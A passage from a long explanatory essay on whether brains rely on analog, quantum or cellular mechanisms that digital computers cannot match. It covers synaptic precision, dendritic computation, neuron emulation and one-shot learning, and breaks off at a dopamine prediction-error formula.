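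Bartol and colleagues looked for pairs of synapses connecting the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair should have had the same history of activity, so if learning sets synaptic strength precisely, they should be equally strong. Strength is hard to see under a microscope, but it closely follows the size of the spine head, a small bulb on the dendrite that receives the signal. The heads in a pair were nearly identical in size, typically varying by 8.3% of their average volume, although across all synapses the largest head was about 60 times the size of the smallest.

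They then calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer has to distinguish neighbouring sizes correctly 69% of the time. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

and log₂(26) is about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. The sample was small, with 17 pairs from three rats in the main comparison, but a match this close would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 tries.

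Later estimates are similar or lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block of tissue with a method that makes fewer assumptions. They found 24 sizes, give or take about five, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports only 1.9 to 3.4 bits (4 to 10 distinguishable states) across several mammals. It attributes the difference in rat hippocampus to the method of estimation. The lowest figures come from experiments on how synapses change. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* cites a few in which synapses seemed to switch between two strengths. If that is typical, synaptic memory is closer to digital than to analog.

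Even the highest of these estimates is small by digital standards. At 4.7 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, a human brain would store about 59 terabytes in its synaptic strengths, which fits on a few hard drives. Engineers often run artificial networks with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights.

Besides its size, a synapse's recent activity affects how likely it is to release transmitter, and other molecules in it may store information. But noise limits the precision of those quantities too, and makes the stored strength slow to read. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse releases transmitter on half of all spikes, setting its strength this precisely requires averaging over 145 spikes, which takes more than two minutes at one spike per second. If it releases transmitter on a tenth of spikes, the number rises to 1,306.

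### From what can be computed to how fast

Noise rules out infinitely precise weights, but a digital simulation of an analog system could still be far too slow to be practical, even if it needs little memory. Whether analog dynamics are necessary in practice depends mainly on how simulation time grows with problem size.

In 1941 Claude Shannon described a general-purpose analog computer, made of units that add, multiply and integrate (accumulate a quantity over time). Two integrators connected in a loop, with the sign of one signal reversed, produce a sine wave. More generally, such machines solve differential equations whose right-hand sides are polynomials. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that these machines can compute exactly what Turing machines can, if they are allowed to approach the answer gradually. Analog machines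 appear able to compute more only if we assume unlimited precision and no noise, and this advantage disappears once the computation has to work despite small disturbances.

Speed is harder to compare, because the same equations describe a slow circuit and a fast one. Mathematically, an infinitely long computation can even finish within a second if each step takes half as long as the last. In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016), Bournez, Graça and Pouly avoided this problem by measuring the length of the path the machine's variables trace out, which doesn't change when everything speeds up. They proved that a problem has a solution of polynomial length on Shannon's machine exactly when a digital computer can solve it in polynomial time. So if a problem needs 2ⁿ steps on a digital computer, Shannon's machine can't solve it with a path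 of length n².

This covers a wide range of analog systems, and plausibly the standard equations for a neuron's membrane, because those rely on exponential functions, which Shannon's machine can generate. Bournez and colleagues don't claim that it covers every differential equation. A polynomial slowdown can also still be large. If a simulation takes n³ steps where the analog system takes n, it takes a million times as many at n = 1,000.

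Ulmann and colleagues note that analog chips can solve some systems of coupled equations in microseconds, because all their parts work at once and never fetch instructions from memory. Analog chips can also use less energy than digital ones. Neurons also work in parallel, but each spike takes a millisecond or two, which is much slower than an operation on any modern chip. An advantage in speed or energy use would be evidence of practical necessity only if it were too large for additional digital hardware to make up.

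### The comparison with Shor's algorithm

Heninger's comparison of neurons with the parts of a quantum computer is a claim about speed. His example was Shor's algorithm, which splits large numbers into their prime factors. An ordinary computer can also factor large numbers, but it takes far longer by any known method.

The algorithm finds a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it can divide successive powers of 7 by 15, which leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again. Since the pattern repeats every four steps, the power halfway through is 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 each share a factor with 15, which is 3 for 48 and 5 for 50. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can prepare a state that combines a huge range of powers and then make the parts of that state interfere, so that a measurement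 is likely to reveal how often the pattern repeats.

Byrnes agreed that machines differ in which operations they do quickly. He noted that an ordinary processor is very fast at a million multiplications that have to happen one after another, but slow at multiplying two large tables of numbers, while a graphics chip is the reverse. Neurons might also have an operation they do quickly. But the case for quantum computers is convincing because people can name the subproblem (finding the pattern), the physical operation that solves it (interference), and how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and Heninger named none of these for the brain.

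Byrnes also pointed out that mathematicians knew how to factor numbers long before anyone thought of quantum computers, and only lacked a fast way to do it. In 2023, by contrast, nobody had a design for a superintelligent machine that worked but ran too slowly, so he concluded that the algorithm was missing. Heninger replied that both the algorithm and the speed were missing, because even if people knew how to model neurons, chips would run the model extremely slowly. That may be true of a detailed model of neurons, but an intelligent machine may not need one.

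One candidate for the subproblem is sampling from a probability distribution, which noisy physical systems do naturally. Engineers are trying to exploit this with thermodynamic computers, whose components fluctuate at random by design. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) describes the better performance of these computers as a hypothesis, notes that a theory of the resources such computations need was still lacking, and analyses how accuracy, time and energy trade off. This kind of analysis is suited to testing Heninger's idea, but an advantage in sampling would support him only if it grew rapidly with the size of the problem and intelligence required solving problems large enough for that growth to matter.

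### Quantum theories of the brain

Heninger suspected that the dynamics of neurons ultimately depend on quantum physics in a way that bits can't easily capture. The physicist Roger Penrose had made a much stronger claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), that human understanding can't be a computation because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of formal rules can prove. Critics reply that his argument works only if mathematicians can be certain that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. Siegelmann and Sontag suggested that their networks offered a possible answer to Penrose without quantum physics, but conceded that infinite precision might be irrelevant to brains because neurons seem imprecise.

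Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later developed a theory about microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. They propose that proteins in the tubes enter quantum superpositions, in which several states exist at once, and that gravity makes these collapse in a way no computer could reproduce. Each collapse is supposed to produce a moment of conscious experience. The theory needs new physics, because a Turing machine can compute anything that ordinary quantum mechanics allows, though it might take much longer on some problems.

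The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain superpositions for long. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them, and in 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that in neurons this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Even the longest is ten billion times shorter than a millisecond. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that different assumptions about microtubules give 10 to 100 microseconds, and that shielding inside the cell might extend this.

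More recent experiments offer some support to each side. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively at room temperature, which is a quantum effect. That year, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. But physicists at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts, and didn't find it. Penrose's supporters can answer that his version doesn't have to produce this radiation.

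The light experiment makes it harder to say that no quantum effect could survive in a cell, but collective emission of light isn't computation. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but they could do that without superposition. Neither experiment measured whether quantum effects help an animal solve a problem. If they did help, and the physics was ordinary quantum mechanics, engineers could try to get the same help from a quantum computer.

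### What a positive result would look like

A task on which a noisy analog system scales better than any digital one would be strong evidence for Heninger's view. The noise would have to stay at a realistic level as the task grew, because otherwise the analog system might get its advantage from ever more precise parts. For the same reason, researchers would have to count precision, energy and the number of components as resources, along with time. The task would also have to be one that general intelligence depends on, at the sizes people deal with.

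A mathematical proof would be the most convincing evidence, but it may be a long way off. If Braverman and colleagues are right, a digital machine can always match a noisy analog system using a moderate amount of memory. Proving that it can't also do so in a moderate amount of time would show that some problems can be solved with moderate memory but not in moderate time. Most computer scientists believe this, but proving it is a famous open problem. Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly, but even there, no one has proved that an ordinary computer can't do the same.

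Measurement is more realistic. Researchers could give the same task to an analog system and to the best digital programs, make it steadily larger, and plot the resources each needs to reach the same accuracy. If the analog system needed four times the resources whenever the task doubled in size, while the digital programs' needs grew by a larger factor with each doubling, the analog system would have the kind of advantage Heninger has in mind. Someone might later find a better digital algorithm, so the evidence would become stronger the longer people tried and failed to find one.

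## How much computation takes place inside a single neuron?

The computation a digital computer would need to match the brain depends partly on how much each neuron does. If a real neuron does little more than a point neuron, one artificial unit could replace it. If it works more like a whole network, simulating a brain would take far more computation, and comparing brains with artificial networks by counting neurons would be misleading. Most of the evidence that neurons do something complicated concerns their dendrites.

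### Three kinds of dendritic spike

The best-studied dendrites belong to pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that ends in a tuft of branches. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews the spikes these dendrites produce, which differ in size, duration and reach.

NMDA spikes depend on a receptor that opens only when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it while the local voltage is high enough to expel the magnesium ion blocking its pore. One active synapse usually can't raise the voltage that far, but several neighbouring synapses active together can. The voltage in that stretch of dendrite then jumps and stays high for 50 to 100 milliseconds. This makes the branch a coincidence detector, which responds strongly only when several inputs arrive close together in space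 and time.

Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, last for tens or hundreds of milliseconds and spread much further. When one reaches the cell body, it can set off a burst of ordinary spikes. Basal dendrites mainly receive signals from the senses, while apical dendrites mainly receive feedback from other parts of the brain. When sensory input makes the neuron fire, the spike also travels back into the dendrites. If feedback reaches the apical dendrites at the same moment, the combination can trigger a calcium spike, and the neuron responds far more strongly than it would to sensory input or feedback alone. Sodium spikes, the third kind, are small and local, and end within milliseconds.

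If each branch responds to its own inputs in this nonlinear way, a simple description of the neuron is

y = f(c₁g(s₁) + c₂g(s₂) + … + cₖg(sₖ))

Here s₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs to the first branch, g is the branch's response, c₁ is how strongly that branch affects the cell body, and f is the response of the whole cell. Each branch acts like one artificial neuron, and the cell body acts like another. By this count, a neuron with 30 branches is equivalent to a two-layer network of 31 artificial neurons.

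### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An artificial neuron that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise, can't compute this function. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but exclusive-or requires 0.

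In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues described a response in human dendrites that gets around this. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) credits their study and one other with the first direct electrical recordings from the dendrites of human cortical neurons. Gidon's team found calcium spikes that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and that shrank as the input grew. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) uses the team's equation for these spikes, in which a spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold has only about 43% of the full current. One input can therefore set off a large spike, while two together go too far above the threshold and suppress it.

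The recordings showed the shrinking spikes, but the exclusive-or came from a computer model based on them. Li and colleagues tested its robustness by simulating human neurons whose synapses fired at random times. The simulated neuron gave the full exclusive-or pattern in at least 18 of 20 runs under each condition they repeated. It failed when all the synapses fired at once, because the voltage fell back before it could suppress anything. Researchers have yet to confirm the whole response in a living neuron.

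Even if human dendrites compute exclusive-or, which a single standard artificial neuron can't, an artificial network can do it with three standard units. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let r be the function that turns negative numbers into zero. One unit computes r(x₁ + x₂), a second computes r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a third subtracts twice the second result from the first. An engineer could also use a single unit whose response rises and then falls as its total input increases.

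### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron by testing how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. Their 2021 paper is the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). The neuron was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a realistic branching shape and many kinds of channel and receptor.

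They fed random input to this model for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial networks to predict from the recent input whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond. They first checked the method on a simple point neuron, for which a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The detailed neuron needed a network with five to eight layers. Their main example had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

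An imitation counted as good enough if it scored at least 0.991 on a standard measure of prediction. A network with this score gives a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike a higher spike probability than one without 99.1% of the time. This is accurate but not perfect. Because most milliseconds contain no spike, false alarms in only 0.2% of them would still add about two spikes per second.

Most of the depth came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them and adjusted the remaining input so that the neuron fired as often as before, a network with one hidden layer met the same standard. The neuron still had all its branches and calcium channels. Confining the synapses to a smaller part of the dendritic tree also made the neuron easier to imitate. The neuron therefore seems hard to imitate because NMDA receptors act in many separate branches at once.

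A seven-layer network can imitate one neuron, but this doesn't show that the neuron can do whatever such a network can. Engineers can train every layer of an artificial network. As Beniaguev and colleagues point out, learning in a neuron mainly changes its synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the imitation, while the later layers stay mostly fixed. They also called the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one. Since the same method had found a tiny network for the point neuron, they thought the bound might be "relatively tight".

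### The same neuron with 8,000 parameters

The bound turned out to be very loose. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated neuron to the same standard with far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The neuron has 1,278 input channels, so the cost per input is easy to work out:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters per input |
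|---|---|---|
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | about 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 210 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 | about 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | about 6 |

The original network needed a lot of computation partly because it had no memory. At every millisecond it had to reprocess a whole stretch of recent input, with separate weights for different delays. An LSTM carries a running summary from each step to the next. The ELM neuron does this more simply, with a set of memory units that fade at different rates. A unit with a 25-millisecond timescale, for example, loses about 63% of its contents in that time. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the inputs and the current memory to calculate how the memory should change.

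The branched version also uses the neuron's shape. It first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they were on the same piece of dendrite, and gives only these sums to the small network. One version used 45 overlapping groups of 65 inputs and worked with 5,329 parameters, about four per input. Grouping inputs without regard to which were neighbours made the predictions worse.

So the 10 million parameters mostly reflected a poor match between the neuron and the kind of network used to imitate it. Similarly, a polygon needs many sides to approximate a circle closely, although a centre and a radius describe the circle exactly. The size of an imitation sets an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, but it sets a lower limit only if someone has ruled out every smaller design. The 8,000 parameters are also only an upper limit, since another team may find a smaller model.

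The neuron is still more complex than a point neuron. When Spieler and colleagues removed the model's hidden layer, its predictions became much worse. The model also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than simple neuron models usually have. The neuron's response is nonlinear and depends on its recent past, but a compact formula captures it well.

Emulating the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 780 quadrillion parameters if each connection needed as many as in the original network, but about 630 trillion at the Branch-ELM's number of parameters per connection. These estimates are crude, because other types of neuron may be easier or harder to imitate, but they show that whether brain emulation seems practically impossible can depend on which network is used to imitate each neuron.

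### What the simulated neuron leaves out

Both teams imitated a simulation, so they could capture only what the simulation contained. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019), the Stanford neurobiologist called the treatment of calcium the most egregious simplification in such models. In a real neuron, calcium moves around the cell and affects other channels, while most models reduce it to a concentration that rises and falls with the current. A neuron may also have a few dozen of some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, and measuring how many of each it has and where they are is very hard.

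Druckmann saw an early version of Beniaguev's work and warned that adding other features of real neurons might require many more layers. He said ten might be manageable, but 500 would be "a pain". The later drop from 10 million parameters to 8,000 weakens this worry, since depth in one kind of network is a poor measure of how much computation is needed. Some worry remains because nobody has shown that a more complete model of a neuron would be just as easy to compress.

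He also objected to testing neurons with random input. Dendrites behave most nonlinearly when inputs arrive together at nearby places, and there is evidence that inputs do arrive this way in living brains. Random inputs may therefore make a neuron look simpler than it is. Beniaguev and colleagues partly answered this by testing their trained network on clustered and synchronised inputs, where it still followed the simulated neuron closely. But the objection may help explain why Spieler and colleagues could treat each stretch of dendrite as simply summing its inputs, since scattered random inputs would set off NMDA spikes less often.

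The imitations also leave out learning, since they reproduce a neuron whose synapses have fixed strengths. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that dendritic compartments are "necessary" for powerful learning from local signals.

A full substitution test would replace every neuron in a working circuit with its imitation and check whether the circuit still did its job. Neither team tried this. Druckmann thought most of the detail could be left out. He suspected that neuroscientists underrate biophysics, but said he would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence included much of it, because there are more efficient ways to produce the same nonlinear responses. He knew of no evidence that matching the brain's performance strictly requires its biophysics. He thought the argument for needing biophysics would have to be that the brain's methods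 are much more efficient, which neuroscience was very far from being able to test.

### Are human neurons more complex?

Much of what is known about dendrites comes from rodents, but in the past decade or so researchers have also studied living human neurons from tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. In *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026) report that the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex have a total length of about 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. Human neurons can also follow changes in their input at up to about 1,000 cycles per second, while mouse neurons hardly follow changes above 100 to 200.

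Longer dendrites leave more room for branches to work independently. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. It also describes a study that applied Beniaguev's method to both species. Artificial networks of every depth tested imitated the human neurons less accurately than the rat neurons.

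This comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute number of layers, because the same kind of network imitated both species. It could still mislead if that kind of network suits human neurons less well. Tore and colleagues suggest that a single human pyramidal neuron might do the work of a multilayered rodent network, but the difference between 25 independent sites and 14 is much smaller than the difference between a single neuron and a multilayered network.

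It is also unclear how much these differences contribute to human intelligence. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons, far more than rats, as well as different connections between them and a much longer childhood in which to learn. If more complex neurons help, a machine might get the same benefit by using more units.

### Artificial networks with dendrites

Researchers can test this by adding dendrites to artificial networks. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) built networks in which each dendrite receives a few inputs and connects to only one cell body. In their main versions, each dendrite receives input from 16 pixels of an image. They compared these dendritic networks with ordinary ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

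The dendritic networks matched the ordinary networks' best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, their best accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 89.3% for the ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the dendritic versions with small patches of input reached 57%, compared with 49%. The largest gain came when the networks were trained on the clothes one category at a time, which tends to make a network forget earlier categories. On this test, the best dendritic network scored about 60% and the ordinary one 28%.

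Making the ordinary networks larger didn't close the gap, because they began to fit the quirks of their training images. But they were a weak baseline, since convolutional networks, which also connect each unit to only a small patch of the image, passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than a decade ago without dendrites. And each dendrite in Chavlis and Poirazi's networks is an ordinary artificial neuron, so their dendritic network is an ordinary network with most of its connections missing. Some networks with connections missing at random performed almost as well. The benefit therefore comes from a wiring pattern, which any digital machine can copy.

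Extra units also didn't help in *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022), which trained networks on several tasks at once by trial and error. An ordinary network did much worse than one with dendrites, even when the ordinary network had 1.7 million more parameters. Learning one task kept undoing what the ordinary network had learned about another, and more units can't fix that. The dendritic network also kept most of its units silent at any moment, so dendrites may not account for all of the difference.

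Spieler and colleagues tested their model neuron on a task that requires detecting whether a path connects two dots in an image presented one pixel at a time. The model had about 100,000 parameters and was right 77% of the time, while a standard transformer (the design behind most language models) failed to learn the task at all. Two networks that engineers had designed for long sequences scored 88% and 98%, with about six times as many parameters but no dendrites.

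Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far of branched neurons and point neurons, in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*. They gave both types the same number of active connections and trained them to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tried two rules for combining signals, one in which inhibition is subtracted from excitation and one in which it divides the response, as it can in a real membrane.

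The branched neurons did better in small populations, but their lead shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections each, they still had a small lead under the first rule but no clear lead under the second. With 6,000 connections each, they were ahead under both. Arranging the same number of compartments in several levels, so that signals passed through one branch after another, didn't improve accuracy on clean images.

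Under strong noise the result reversed, and point neurons did substantially better with both rules. A point neuron adds up thousands of inputs before it responds, so random errors tend to cancel, whereas each small branch responds to only a few inputs. With the dividing rule, spreading a neuron's 6,000 connections over two compartments instead of 120 raised accuracy under noise by 13.9 percentage points. Chavlis and Poirazi had found that dendrites made networks more robust to noise, but they scored networks on small size as well as accuracy.

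If dendrites are necessary in practice, their advantage should grow as networks get larger. In Safaai and colleagues' experiments, this advantage shrank as they added neurons, although image classification on this scale is far from general intelligence. They also replaced the dense layers in a network as wide as AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. The dendritic version was usefully smaller once trained, but it performed only about as well as the original.

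Brains may have a stronger reason to use dendrites than computers do. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) points out that dendrites provide surface area for many synapses in a limited space. A brain made of point neurons might need more cells and more long fibres to do the same work, and they would all have to fit inside the skull. A program on an ordinary chip needs no physical fibre for each connection, so it can use extra units in place of dendritic branches.

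## Does fast, lifelong learning depend on particular cells and molecules?

The artificial networks that imitated single neurons copied cells whose synapses never changed. Synapses in a living brain change constantly, and each lasting change requires a long chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Learning is a good place to look for anything that living cells have and machines need, because it is where brains most clearly outdo artificial networks. You can walk down a street once and recognise it years later, whereas a network trained by backpropagation usually needs many repetitions and may lose old skills as it learns new ones.

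### Learning a place in one lap

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. According to Donald Hebb's classic 1949 theory of learning, a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell repeatedly helps to make the receiving cell fire. To strengthen a synapse this way, experimenters usually had to pair the two cells' activity dozens of times, within tens of milliseconds of each other. That is too slow, and the timing is too strict, for a mouse that has to remember where it found food this morning.

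In 2017 a team of neuroscientists reported a much faster mechanism. They recorded the voltage inside single hippocampal neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. The neurons had no place field at first. Then the neurons had plateau potentials, which are long-lasting calcium spikes in the dendrites, either naturally or because the researchers injected current. On later laps, each neuron fired near the part of the track where its plateau potentials had occurred. Natural place fields formed after plateau potentials on an average of only 1.4 laps, and artificial ones after about five.

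The neurons also began to respond to places that the mouse had passed nearly four seconds before the plateau potential, even though the neurons had been silent at that time. The field was wider if the mouse ran faster during the lap that created it, as expected if the mechanism links everything within a fixed period. The team named this mechanism behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

The mechanism depends on particular molecules. In slices of hippocampus, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors reduced the strengthening by 84%, and a drug that blocks one type of calcium channel reduced it by 73%. The second drug also greatly weakened new place fields in running mice. The review *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* reports that place cells become less selective in mice with a mutation in CaMKII, a calcium-activated enzyme.

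Mice also seem to use this plasticity when they learn naturally. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* found that silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap as mice learned a task. The plasticity also extends beyond places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, researchers used light to trigger similar calcium events in single neurons while mice smelled odours, and the neurons then began responding to an odour.

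Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed the same neurons for seven days while mice learned a task. The number of neurons with a stable place field grew over the week, and these neurons mostly represented what the mice had learned. But their fields showed signs of the same rapid plasticity each time they reappeared. The hippocampus may therefore partly rebuild a lasting memory in every session.

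### A one-shot rule for simple neurons

*A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (Wu and Maass, 2025) reduces the mechanism to a rule for synapses with only two strengths, 0 and 1. In real neurons, inputs that arrive within a few seconds of a plateau potential strengthen weak synapses, and inputs slightly further away in time weaken strong ones. Plateau potentials arrive more or less at random, so Wu and Maass replaced this timing with chance. In the simplest version of their rule, a plateau potential flips the weight of every active input, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

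Suppose 20 of the neuron's inputs are active when a mouse sees a certain corner. Each has weight 0, and the neuron fires only if its total input exceeds 10, so at first it doesn't respond to the corner. One plateau potential raises all 20 weights to 1, so the corner now produces a total of 20 and the neuron fires. If the mouse later sees only part of the corner and 12 of the inputs are active, the total is 12 and the neuron still fires. The neuron has learned the corner from one example and can recall it from an incomplete view.

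With the rule, Wu and Maass reproduced both the sudden appearance of place fields and the effect of running speed on their width. They also built a memory from McCulloch and Pitts's on-or-off neurons that stored each item after one presentation and recalled items from partial cues. The standard model of this kind of memory, the Hopfield network, needs weights with more possible values as it stores more items. The new rule also made the memories of similar items less alike, as happens in human memory.

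Other teams have found different short descriptions of this plasticity. *The calcitron* treats the plateau potential as a teaching signal that strengthens all the synapses active at that moment and weakens the rest. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, gave each synapse eligibility traces, which are temporary marks that fade over seconds and become lasting changes if a plateau potential arrives in time. In a program, such a trace is a number that shrinks at each step. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* uses the plasticity to store memories quickly in a network whose neurons connect to one another.

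Modellers did all this without knowing exactly how the cell does it. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* reports that researchers have replicated the effect many times, but that its biological mechanism remains unclear. This is good evidence that the effect can be separated from the chemistry. The evidence would be stronger if the models covered everything the plasticity does, but *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* reports that how new place fields form is still poorly understood.

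Computers can easily store something after one exposure, as they do whenever someone saves a file. Deciding what is worth storing and using it sensibly later is harder. In the brain, input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, triggers the plateau potentials. Wu and Maass treat these potentials as random, so their model explains how a memory gets stored but not why the brain stores some moments and not others.

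### Error signals in dendrites

Learning from a mistake requires determining which of a network's many connections to change. Backpropagation does this by sending an error backwards through every layer. Hu and colleagues explain that most neuroscientists doubt brains do the same, because the method needs feedback connections that mirror the forward ones and a record of each layer's activity until the error comes back.

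Dendrites offer a possible alternative. Since sensory input and feedback reach different dendrites of a pyramidal neuron, the cell could compare the two locally. A simple version of the rule is

change in weight = η × (a − b) × x

Here x is the activity of one input, b is the neuron's response to its basal (sensory) input, a is the target response set by the apical (feedback) signal, and η sets the speed of learning. If b is 0.5, a is 0.7, x is 1 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02. If a − b is proportional to the error that backpropagation would calculate for the neuron, the two methods change the weights in the same direction.

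The best evidence that brains do something like backpropagation comes from Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT. They let mice control a picture on a screen with the activity of a few cortical neurons. Activity in some of these neurons turned the picture towards its target, while activity in others turned it away. Signals in the apical dendrites carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs for the two groups, and disrupting these signals disrupted learning. This suggests that each neuron gets a correction suited to its own role, not just a general signal of success or failure.

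In 2018, João Sacramento and colleagues trained a simulated network with separate dendritic compartments to recognise handwritten digits. Its error rate was about 2%, close to that of ordinary backpropagation. The method may not match backpropagation on harder tasks. That year, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several other biologically plausible learning rules did well on digits but much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

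So in this case the machines' method is the one that works at scale, and the dendritic rule is an attempt to explain how a brain could come close to it. Hu and colleagues suggest that local rules could help on brain-inspired chips, where moving information takes a lot of resources, but accept that backpropagation remains highly effective on ordinary hardware. The brain might still have a better rule. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argue that the brain first settles into the activity it should have produced and only then changes its synapses, and they found that learning this way was faster than backpropagation on several tasks. They showed this in simulations on digital computers, so the result is hard to use as evidence that learning needs living cells.

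### Memory inside a single cell

Some researchers think that brains store memories inside neurons as well as in the connections between them. Much of the evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone, then feels a puff of air on its eye, and learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, normally fire continuously but learn to pause at the right moment. The usual explanation was that other neurons supply signals with different delays, and the Purkinje cell learns which signals to respond to.

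In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University tested this in ferrets. Instead of playing the tone, they stimulated the fibres that run directly to the Purkinje cell, which bypassed the earlier neurons. They replaced the puff by stimulating a second kind of fibre. The cells still learned to pause at a time that matched the training interval, up to hundreds of milliseconds, although nothing in the input marked that time. They kept pausing at that time when the team blocked the local inhibitory neurons. The researchers concluded that the timer is inside the cell.

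The psychologist Randy Gallistel uses this result in a larger argument. An animal that finds its way home or anticipates a meal has to store quantities such as distances and durations and retrieve them for later computations. The strength of a synapse reflects many experiences mixed together, and Gallistel doesn't see how a particular number could be recovered from it. He suggests that the numbers are stored in molecules inside the cell, perhaps in something like RNA.

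Some memories seem to survive the loss of synapses, and flatworms reportedly keep traces of their training after losing their heads and growing new ones. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and proposed a compromise in which molecules store what the animal has learned about how the world works, while synapses store what it needs to quickly infer what is happening now.

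If Gallistel is right, neuroscience textbooks will need rewriting, but his view is fairly favorable to digital machines, because he argues that the brain must contain something like a computer's read-write memory. A program can reproduce the Purkinje cell's timing by storing one delay for each cell and adjusting it after each trial.

Molecular memory could still mean that brain emulation needs much more storage. The DNA in a human cell holds about 1.5 gigabytes. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons stored a thousandth of that amount in other molecules, the total would be about 130 petabytes, over 2,000 times the 59 terabytes estimated from synaptic strengths. Nobody has shown that neurons store anything like this much. The timed pause alone is easy to replace, but nobody can test whether a simpler memory could replace the molecules in general until someone finds them and learns to read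 them.

### Chemical signals and glia

Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons respond and learn. Dopamine is the best understood. Dopamine neurons fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward, stop responding to the reward once a signal predicts it, and fire less if the predicted reward doesn't come. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this matches a quantity from reinforcement learning, the prediction error:

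δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

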